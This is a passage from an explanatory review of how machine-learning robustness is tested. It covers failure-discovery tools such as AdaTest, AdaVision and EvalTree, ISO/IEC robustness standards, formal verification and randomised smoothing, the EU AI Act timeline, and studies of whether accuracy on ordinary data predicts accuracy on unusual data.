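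A linear classifier's straight boundary cannot fit many scattered mistakes, so the classifier mainly picks up a pattern that the mistakes share. Jain and colleagues measure the strength of this pattern by how well the classifier predicts errors on pictures it was not trained on. This gives some protection against chance patterns, which should not help predict errors on new pictures.

One test of the method used celebrity photographs chosen so that most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the pictures but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. Another test used training data in which one type of each kind of object or animal was rare, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. For 80% of the kinds, the caption that best matched the failure direction named the rare type.

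On real chest X-rays, the method found a pattern that nobody had planted. Among patients without fluid around the lungs, 38% of the X-rays had been taken from front to back, but these made up 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the X-rays the method flagged. The usual back-to-front view requires a patient well enough to stand, so the model may have been treating the front-to-back view as a sign of illness.

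Developers can also use the direction to repair the model. They can add the spare labelled pictures furthest along it to the training data or, if they have no spare pictures, give the caption to an image generator. For a model that had trouble with "a photo of a white cat on the grass", Jain and colleagues generated 100 pictures per class from captions like this one and retrained the last layer. This raised accuracy on real pictures of the hard kind more than retraining with generated pictures of ordinary cats did. But the method gives only one direction per class, so if a class has several unrelated weaknesses, it finds only the most prominent.

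### Writing new test cases with AdaTest

Domino and the failure directions can only find weaknesses that already appear in a labelled dataset. AdaTest, by Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, makes new cases. A language model writes tests and a person decides which are valid:

1. The user starts with a few tests on a topic, even ones the model under test passes.
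2. AdaTest shows about seven of these to a language model, which writes dozens of similar ones.
3. It runs the new tests on the model under test and sorts them by how badly it did.
4. The user looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics.
5. The next round starts from these, with the worst failures given the most influence.

One user was testing a commercial system that judged whether a text was positive. The system gave "This is not good" a 0% probability of being positive. A few rounds of suggestions led to "I didn't think the pizza was any good", which it scored at 28%, and then to "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it scored at 94%.

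Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Another 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a content filter would call toxic, and found about ten times as many with AdaTest as by typing their own. The results also depended on who did the testing: when participants wrote on behalf of the other political side, people from that side were only half as likely to accept the statements as something they might post.

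Ribeiro and Lundberg then retrained models on the failures and tested them again. The first repair often introduced a new fault. One sentiment model stopped labeling neutral statements about immigration as negative, but it then labeled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral, which the next round of testing caught. Accuracy on a difficult outside test of duplicate questions rose from 44.4% to 53.8% after several such rounds, but fell to 32.9% when a model was retrained on CheckList's templates without further rounds.

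### Finding new pictures with AdaVision

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to images with a tool called AdaVision. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool uses CLIP to fetch matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user marks a few of them as passes or failures for the model being tested. The next search combines the description with the embeddings of up to three marked pictures, preferably failures, so the results shift towards pictures the model gets wrong. A language model suggests further topics. In a study with 40 participants, this feedback helped people find almost twice as many failures as searching by description alone. Participants found, for example, that a leading classifier wrongly identified microwaves on empty kitchen counters and that Google's object detector missed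 stop signs partly covered by snow.

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino, using new pictures to guard against chance results. If a description captures a real weakness, new pictures that match it should also cause errors. The researchers took 30 descriptions from each method, covering six kinds of object, fetched 50 new pictures for each usable description, and counted the failures.

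| Failure rate on new pictures (%) | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Domino, first version | 8.6 | 20.4 |
| Domino, second version | 7.3 | 25.5 |
| AdaVision | 28.5 | 56.9 |

The AdaVision users tested only ViT-H/14, the stronger of the two classifiers, yet the weaknesses they found were even worse in ResNet-50. Domino's figures exclude descriptions that were nonsensical or named the wrong object, which made up 62% of the descriptions from its first version and 33% from its second. Including them would make its figures even worse. Domino was at a disadvantage because it had to use ImageNet's validation pictures, on which ViT-H/14 makes few mistakes. The AdaVision users could search billions of pictures and drop unproductive topics.

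To repair the weaknesses, Gao and colleagues retrained ViT-H/14 on 600 pictures from the AdaVision topics. Accuracy on other pictures from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. Retraining instead on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects raised accuracy on the AdaVision topics to 82.5%, so slightly more than half of the improvement did not depend on having found the weaknesses.

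### Weakness profiles of language models

Most language models are tested on thousands of questions, and a single score doesn't show which ones they fail. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions by the ability each requires. A language model first describes that ability, and an embedding places similar abilities close together. EvalTree then divides the questions into clusters and keeps dividing them until every branch ends in a single question. Finally, a language model names each branch. On a mathematics test, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions on counting combinations, but 49.1% of those on geometric relationships that use trigonometry.

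EvalTree lists a model's weaknesses by working down from the top of its tree and testing whether accuracy on each branch is significantly below a threshold the user sets. It reports a branch only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are also weak. A model that is good at arithmetic but bad at abstract algebra therefore gets "abstract algebra" on its list and not "algebra". When Zeng and colleagues generated training questions for the listed weaknesses, accuracy improved 2.5 times as much as with questions on mathematics in general. EvalTree does not correct for the number of branches it tests. Zeng and colleagues advise users to allow for this when choosing the threshold, but leave the amount to them.

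### Searches that run without a person

AdaTest and AdaVision rely on a person to discard invalid tests. Several tools from 2026 use another model instead. Most of them test vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *FuzzingRL* (2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method in which engineers feed a program many varied inputs until it fails. FuzzingRL rewrites questions in eight ways, such as rephrasing them or adding a plausible detail that the picture does not support.

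Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, train a questioner model by trial and error. It looks at a picture and asks questions, the model under test answers, and a third model, the verifier, checks both. The questioner's reward for a question is

$$R=\lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}}+\delta_{\text{wording}})\,V\,(1-C)-\lambda_2\,(1-V)$$

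V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the answer is correct. The questioner therefore earns a positive reward only for valid questions that get wrong answers. The two δ terms shrink when a question resembles earlier failures on the same picture or opens with the same words as many earlier ones. Without them, the questioner could keep asking about a single weakness.

*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), which presents a small vision-language model for phones and similar devices, describes a search program that keeps its own catalogue of the model's suspected weaknesses. The program samples images more often from sources that have caused failures, but continues to sample the others. People supplied the first hypotheses. Over successive rounds, the program rewrote all of them and found problems in categories the original hypotheses had not covered, including refusals and gibberish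 arithmetic.

Automated checking adds a source of false alarms. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly and the checker grades 95% of answers correctly, half of the reported failures will be the checker's mistakes. Testing new cases would not expose these mistakes, because the checker can repeat them. In the 2026 study by Jain, Yang and colleagues, people agreed with 80% of the automatic evaluator's judgments about whether a question was valid and 75% of its judgments about whether the answer was right.

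*VLTest* (2026) looks for failures that occur only when the picture and the question both change, so it checks each candidate failure by also testing each change separately. This check rejected 22.5% of the candidates. With the tool's default settings, people agreed with 89% to 95% of the failures it reported.

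## The view that a system needs a stated domain, thresholds and proofs

An inspection can produce a long list of failures without settling whether a system is fit for use. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong in a quiet room and 12% wrong when other people talk in the background. The increase may be acceptable for shopping lists but not in an operating theatre, and it hardly matters if the recogniser will only be used in a soundproof booth. Standards bodies and safety engineers therefore want developers to state the domain of use, the perturbations and the largest acceptable drop in performance before testing. Where the mathematics allows it, they also want a proof that the drop will stay within that limit.

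ISO/IEC's 2021 report gives robustness to inputs unlike the training data as an example of a goal that is too vague to test. The same network could meet this goal completely or not at all, depending on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks. For the recogniser, a usable goal might be that word accuracy falls by at most three percentage points when the background speech is at least 15 decibels quieter than the speaker. Testers can check whether the system stays within that limit, even if they disagree about whether it is the right one.

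ISO/IEC (2023), the part of the same series on mathematical proofs, requires developers to describe the domain by clearly defined attributes. For a face detector, the description could specify that the face is at least 40 pixels wide and high and more than 70% visible, and that the camera is between 20 degrees below and 30 degrees above straight on. A written description makes omissions easier to spot. This one leaves out the weather, so a buyer who wants to mount the camera outdoors knows to ask about it.

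### The six-step workflow

The 2021 report sets out a general procedure:

1. **State the goals.** The team decides what to test, how to measure it and what counts as a pass.
2. **Plan the tests.** It chooses the methods, data and edge cases, and writes them into a protocol similar to the plan for a clinical trial.
3. **Run the tests,** in the real world, in simulation or both.
4. **Analyse the outcomes** with the measures from step 1.
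5. **Interpret the results.**
6. **Decide whether the system met the objective.** If it did not, the team returns to whichever earlier step needs to change.

A team could abuse the last step, because it allows them to go back and change the measures as well as the tests. Replacing a measure that the system failed with a more forgiving one doesn't make the system more robust. An outsider can at least see the change in the written protocol.

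For step 2, the report distinguishes three types of method.

| Method | How it works | Example of a question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measures performance on specified datasets | How many defective units does the factory produce? |
| Formal | Proves a mathematical property over a domain | Does the system always stay within its safety limits? |
| Empirical | Relies on trials, observation and expert judgement | Is the behaviour in this scenario satisfactory? |

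ImageNet-C is a statistical test, because anyone can run it again on the same pictures and compare the scores. An engineer's judgment of how well a car handles snow on a test drive is an empirical test, and another engineer might judge it differently. According to the report, none of the three kinds of test assesses robustness as a whole, so evaluators usually combine them.

### Duties at each stage of a system's life

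ISO/IEC's 2025 draft covers statistical methods in more detail and assigns tasks to each stage of a system's life.

| Stage | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Inception | Specify the perturbations, the robustness goals and the measures. Set thresholds and justify them. |
| Design and development | Describe the data, including ranges, missing values and noise. Set new thresholds for newly discovered risks. |
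| Verification and validation | Test each part of the domain against its threshold. Test perturbations one at a time where possible, then in meaningful combinations. |
| Deployment | Check whether new hardware or less precise arithmetic has made the network less robust. |
| Operation | Regularly collect representative data and test against the same thresholds, more often for riskier uses. |
| Continuous learning, if any | Test the updated network on both the old and the new data. |
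| Re-evaluation | Repeat the earlier tests and record how the network and its domain have changed. |
| Retirement | Make a final assessment to help the designers of the next system. |

The combinations matter because perturbations can reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. A camera system might lose two points of accuracy at dusk and two in rain, but fifteen in rain at dusk (invented figures). A team that tested only one condition at a time would miss the larger loss.

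The deployment stage covers a risk unrelated to unusual inputs. Engineers often store a network's numbers with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This can slightly change its outputs, so laboratory results may not apply to the version customers receive.

The draft also accepts robustness by organisational means, such as detecting an unusual input and handing control to an operator. The evaluator then has to test the detector.

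### Setting thresholds beforehand

The type of threshold depends on the test. Evaluators can limit the drop in performance, the percentage of failures in targeted tests such as CheckList's, or the estimated probability that a random perturbation will change the answer. In each case, they have to choose the limit before the assessment.

Showing that failures are rare requires many tests. If a system passes all of n independent random tests, its failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. To show a rate below one in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the result applies only to the distribution from which the tests were drawn.

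The draft doesn't recommend any figures. Evaluators have to derive them from the task, the context and existing good practice, so two companies could test the same model for the same use and reach opposite verdicts. If a team sets no threshold at inception, it may choose one during development, based on the model's baseline performance. This is practical for a new technology, but it tempts the team to pick a threshold that the model already meets.

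Two of the draft's measures have no pass mark and serve only to compare models. One estimates the smallest perturbation that could change a network's answer. If the winning class leads by 0.6 and the lead can shrink by at most 3 per unit of change in the input, the answer is safe for changes smaller than 0.2. But the method estimates that maximum rate from samples, and if the true maximum is 6, the safe distance is only 0.1. The other measure uses the curvature of the network's outputs, on the theory that a simpler shape means a more robust network. A curvature value does not translate into a number of errors, so it is hard to say what value would be good enough.

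ISO/IEC closed voting on the draft on 28 April 2026, but StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* still listed it as a draft in September.

### Proving that an answer stays the same

A network that passes every test could still fail on an untested input. Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once. In ISO/IEC's 2023 standard, the engineer describes the network and the requirement mathematically, then applies a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

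The most common requirement is that every input within a given distance of a test input gets the same answer. Let f_k(x) be the network's score for class k, and let c be the class it chooses for the input x. The requirement is

$$f_c(x')>f_k(x')\quad\text{for all }k\neq c\text{ and all }x'\text{ with }\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value. If ε is 2/255, each colour value in a picture may change by up to two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

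This property is local, so a proof for one photograph of a car doesn't cover the next photograph. It can also hold when the answer is wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which they can prove that the answer stays the same.

Interval propagation, the simplest method of proof, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each number inside the network. For example, a neuron might compute relu(2a − b), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero, a is between 0.9 and 1.1, and b is between 0.4 and 0.6.

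1. Doubling a gives a number between 1.8 and 2.2.
2. Subtracting b gives at least 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and at most 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8.
3. Both limits are positive, so relu leaves them unchanged and the output lies in [1.2, 1.8].

If the network returns "yes" whenever this output exceeds 1, it will return "yes" for every permitted a and b. In a larger network, the interval becomes an input to the next layer.

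Intervals can also be too wide. Suppose the network has a second neuron, relu(2a − 0.9), and picks the class whose neuron has the higher output. The second output lies in [0.9, 1.3], which overlaps with the first neuron's [1.2, 1.8], so the intervals do not show which output is higher. Yet the first is always higher by 0.9 − b, which is at least 0.3. The intervals do not reflect this because they allow a to be 0.9 in the first neuron and 1.1 in the second.

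Splitting the range solves the problem. If a is at most 1, the first output is at least 1.2 and the second at most 1.1. If a is at least 1, the first is at least 1.4 and the second at most 1.3. The first class has the higher output in both halves, which completes the proof. Most leading verifiers use this technique, called branch and bound.

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it always reaches a proof or a counterexample given enough time. Interval propagation without splitting is sound but incomplete. Splitting can make it complete for many networks, but the number of cases may double with every neuron whose input could be either positive or negative, so 50 such neurons could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Statistical tests can find counterexamples, but they are not sound because they can miss a failure.

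### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current verifiers perform. Thirteen programs competed in the main track, which had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

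The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without splitting, solved 1,551.

Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, Vibecheck never did, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to notice. The organisers therefore include some problems with known answers, and eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

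A buyer should not expect a verifier to handle 94% of the networks in commercial use, because the people who proposed the problems chose networks and time limits that verifiers had some chance of managing. The largest network had 138 million parameters, and Llama-3.1-405B has about 3,000 times as many. Two of the image classifiers were transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but each had fewer than 80,000 parameters.

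Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained specifically to make proofs possible. The last column shows the share of pictures on which α,β-CROWN reached no conclusion within 1,000 seconds.

| Dataset and permitted change | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
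| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |

By comparison, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested in 2019 was 98.4% accurate. For most uses, a guarantee against changes of 2/255 would not be worth losing 15 points of ordinary accuracy.

The two networks for 2/255 also show how much certified accuracy depends on the verifier. The wider one looks less robust, but if every undecided case were provable, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower one.

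### Randomised smoothing

Another method can give guarantees for much larger networks because it needs only their answers, not their internal calculations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The developer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original input only slightly changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can only slightly change how often the network gives each answer.

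Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change for any input closer than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

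The formula comes from the worst case. If the input moves by a distance r, p_A can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and p_B can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). In the example, both reach 50% at a distance of 0.64, and beyond that the runner-up class could become the most probable.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on a single clean input. It is also slightly uncertain, because the developer estimates the probabilities from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above about 0.87. With p_B at most 0.13, the radius shrinks to about 0.56. More noise would increase the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but it also makes the inputs harder to recognise, so p_A usually falls.

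### Small distances and meaningful changes

Critics object that small distances have little to do with the atypical data people worry about. The radius of 0.64 is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If they all change equally, each can change by only about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or three steps out of 255, before the picture leaves that radius. Fog that brightened every value by 0.15 would move the picture by 8.3, or 13 times the radius. An Austrian accent is also not a small change to the sound wave of a German one, and a patient with a rare disease is not a slightly altered version of a typical patient.

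Researchers in verification reply that they can measure a change by its cause. ISO/IEC's 2023 standard gives the example of proving that a network still classifies a car as a car when the picture is rotated by up to five degrees. The rotation can move many pixels a long way, but one number, the angle, describes it. The engineer puts a function g in front of the classifier f, where g(x, z) applies a change of strength z to the picture x, and proves that f(g(x, z)) gives the same class for every z in a chosen range.

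Several problems in the 2026 competition work like this. In one, a generative network slants handwritten digits, and the verifier has to show that a classifier still labels them correctly. Another uses a 3D model of indoor scenes to calculate how a picture changes when the camera moves or turns. The permitted movements are still tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

A third group of problems concerns the wording of sentences and involves two classifiers. One has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other screens medical questions. The researchers made many variants of each sentence, with typing errors, different words or a new phrasing, and turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around all the variants, and the verifier has to prove that everything inside it gets the same answer. However,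 somebody could phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and the proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

Some proofs do not need a test example. The competition includes 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write a rule for a whole range of situations and verify that the network follows it in all of them.

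The reply is therefore convincing for changes that a few numbers can describe, such as rotation, brightness or the position of an aircraft. It is weaker for fog, because a proof about simulated fog applies to real fog only to the extent that the simulation is accurate. For dialects and rare diseases, nobody has a formula that turns typical cases into all the atypical ones, so a developer who wants to know how the recogniser handles Austrian speech still has to record Austrian speakers.

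### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will soon make stating and testing robustness a legal matter for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and developers may use backups or other redundancy to make them so.

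These obligations were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, as National Law Review reported. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products already covered by EU safety law.

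European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a page of questions and answers, explains that a company that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, so the authorities have to show that its system breaks the law. The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission has asked for a standard on robustness, among other subjects. International standards could supply some of the content, but the Commission does not accept them automatically. It asked for a new European standard on quality management because the existing international one has different aims.

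Catalogue records differ on whether the draft European standard prEN 18229-2 covers robustness. The Serbian standards institute's record, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2*, gives the draft's title as "Accuracy and robustness". The German institute's entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives the same title and dates the draft January 2027, but its summary describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the title as "Transparency". DIN also lists a separate Part 4 on accuracy, which began on 4 August 2026. The committee has probably split the old Part 2 and reused its number, in which case robustness may get its own part. Article 15 will apply to companies with stand-alone high-risk systems in about a year, and there is not yet a finished European standard for testing robustness.

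## Does performance on ordinary data predict performance on atypical data?

If performance on ordinary data predicts performance on atypical data, developers can concentrate on ordinary accuracy and skip most special tests. Whether it predicts well enough depends partly on what a buyer needs to know. A buyer choosing between two models only needs to know that the one with the higher ordinary score will also do better on unusual inputs. Deciding whether a model is good enough to use at all also requires knowing how far its accuracy will fall. Miller and colleagues found a straight-line relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy across thousands of models. A buyer could use it for both decisions, but only for shifts where someone has already fitted the line, and only if the new model also falls on it.

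### Where the line breaks

One known exception is the detection of tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) started with ten image networks that differed only in their random seed. They retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, the retrained models that did better on slides from familiar hospitals tended to do worse on slides from the new one.

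The accuracies on familiar slides were so close together that this pattern was hard to see. The team therefore also trained 24 copies of the last layer at once, with a penalty when two copies relied on the same features. The accuracies of these models covered a wider range. Accuracy on familiar and new slides rose together up to a point, after which models that did better on familiar slides did worse on new ones.

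An invented example shows how both trends can arise. Suppose a model classifies some pictures by the object and the rest by the background. Classifying by the object is right 80% of the time, both on ordinary pictures and on shifted pictures, where the backgrounds have changed. Classifying by the background is right 95% of the time on ordinary pictures but only 20% of the time on shifted ones.

| Share of pictures judged by background | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on shifted pictures |
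|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 100% | 95% | 20% |

A model that relies more on the background loses four points on shifted pictures for each point it gains on ordinary ones. But if the model in the middle row gets better at recognising objects, so that judging by the object is right 90% of the time, its accuracy rises to 92.5% on ordinary pictures and 55% on shifted ones. Models will therefore form a rising line if they differ mainly in skill, but show a trade-off if they differ mainly in which features they rely on.

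The pattern a researcher sees depends on which models they include. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained in the ordinary way for ten passes through the data, and plotted those from all ten starting networks together, the trade-off disappeared. These models had almost the same accuracy on familiar hospitals but very different accuracy on the new one. Many studies also discard every model that falls short of the best accuracy on ordinary data, so they cannot find one that is more robust but somewhat less accurate on ordinary data.

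The team found inverse relationships, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. They could not estimate how common such cases are. Their results also do not show that the trade-off is unavoidable, since methods that build in extra knowledge about tissue slides outperformed all of their models on data from both familiar and new hospitals.

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relationship between performance on ordinary and atypical data. Sanyal and colleagues used coloured digits like those in Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, flipped some of the labels at random and trained networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. When few labels were wrong, networks that did better on ordinary digits also did better on digits whose colour was less informative, but when many were wrong, networks that did better on ordinary digits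 did worse on the digits with less informative colour.

In their larger experiment, the team trained more than 400 models on satellite pictures of 30 kinds of object. In the training data, the region of the world was correlated with the kind of object, and the team corrupted each label with 50% probability.

| Training labels | Did the models fit every training label? | Relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy |
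|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Half corrupted | Yes | Inverse |
| Half corrupted | No, for example because training stopped early | Positive, but weaker |

To fit a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details of the picture, because the features that identify the object point to the correct label. Sanyal and colleagues call these details nuisance features. They do little harm until a shift in the data changes them.

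For a simple linear classifier, the team proved a lower limit on this harm. Suppose the classifier uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. A shift changes each feature by a random amount with spread σ, and on average pushes against the classifier's weights with strength γ. If an input had a positive score of at most C, and C is below kτγ, then

$$P(\text{the answer changes})\;\ge\;1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

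With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1 (invented values), the shift changes the answer at least 12% of the time if the classifier uses 25 nuisance features, 89% if it uses 50, and over 99.9% if it uses 100.

Collecting more data of the same quality can make this worse, because it adds more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with one useful feature among 300 and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised ordinary accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy. This weakens the case that developers mainly need more data, since web data contain many errors. However, corrupting half the labels is extreme, and the satellite models that had not memorised the errors still showed a positive relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy. A developer who cleans the labels or stops training early can probably avoid the reversal.

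### Have training data made the test cases typical?

Even where the linear relationship between accuracy on ordinary and atypical data holds, it may be weak evidence about atypical data if the test cases are no longer atypical for the model. CLIP recognised sketches far better than models trained on ImageNet, but it was trained on images from the web, where sketches are common.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether close matches in the training data explained the result (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023). They started with LAION, an open collection of captioned web pictures, removed duplicates and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they deleted every web picture that was more similar to the sketch than its closest match in ImageNet was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. They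 then trained a CLIP model from scratch on the rest.

A CLIP model trained without the close matches scored 44.8% on sketches, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full collection. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary images, would be expected to score about 14%. The close matches therefore accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage, and the team credited the rest to other properties of the data, such as scale and diversity.

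The earlier study had deleted only the closest matches. If a test picture was a sketch of a dog, the training data could still contain thousands of sketches of cats and horses. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, an overlapping team, published a follow-up in 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They found that at least 6.4% of the pictures left in one of the pruned collections were sketches, paintings or other renditions. This time they tried to remove all renditions. They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and kept only the 57 million pictures that it identified as photographs with high confidence. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets.

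| Training data (57 million pictures each) | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training set contained none. The proportion lost was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so collecting more photographs would probably not have closed the gap. This overturns the more optimistic reading of the 2023 experiment, at least for renditions.

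Models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions in their training data to reach the same accuracy on renditions. On unusual photographs, such as ObjectNet's odd angles, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as ordinary CLIP models. But a large collection of photographs probably includes many odd angles, so this robustness may also come from similar images in the training data.

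Broad training data therefore help mainly because they include the unusual cases. This helps a company that can collect Austrian speech for its recogniser, but it gives little reassurance about conditions missing from the data.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

*LAION-C*, a benchmark built to test such conditions, distorts ImageNet pictures in six ways that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. Each distortion has five levels of strength. The task has only 16 broad categories, such as "dog" and "boat", so random guessing is right about 6% of the time.

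The table shows the results, averaged over all five levels, for an existing large vision model pretrained on two billion web pictures. The last column shows the results after the team trained the model further on pictures with these distortions.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | After training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted pictures | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
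| Digital glitches | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Average accuracy across the six distortions rose from 57% to 88% after the extra training. The distorted pictures therefore still contained enough information to identify most of the objects, although the retrained model may have used cues that people would not. A buyer could infer very little about accuracy on the distorted pictures from almost perfect accuracy on ordinary ones. Scores on ImageNet-C, the older benchmark of damaged pictures, were not much more help, because models with similar scores near the top of that benchmark differed widely on LAION-C.

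A model with a low score may still do as well as a person. The team chose the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision model could only guess. They also tested 19 students, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models roughly matched the best student on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and clearly did better on the other three distortions. On the strongest vertical lines, people still beat every model. The comparison somewhat favours the models because it uses the best of 58 for each condition, and a buyer can't switch models whenever conditions change. Even so, people had been far ahead in similar tests a few years earlier.

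The models and the students often made their mistakes on different pictures. The team suspects that models get some of their accuracy from cues such as the background, which helps as long as the distortion leaves the background visible.

In September 2026, a team led by Biyu J. He of New York University published tests of more than 200 vision networks in the journal *iScience*. The team altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture of objects separately to find out which features people and networks rely on. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports that every type of network did worse than people when only the overall shape was available. The researchers suggest that ordinary training on large picture collections teaches networks to rely on texture, because an object's texture often predicts its label.

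This fits the critics' account of shortcuts, and with so many networks tested, the weakness is unlikely to come from one design. But a weakness that all networks share does not show that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide. If the most accurate networks were also the closest to people on shape, accuracy would still predict how the networks rank, even though they all fell short of people. Voss reports neither the size of the gap nor whether it shrinks as networks improve.

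### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Current language models also fail on questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, has 544 questions on 20 elementary skills. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies got these wrong, in a year when AI has helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

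Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and used two main scores. The ceiling score gives credit if a model succeeds at least once in four tries. The consistency score, called family pass^4, requires all sixteen answers in a family of similar questions to be right. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right and reached 100% on the ceiling score, but averaged 85.8% on consistency.

Part of this difference is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four tries in a row right only

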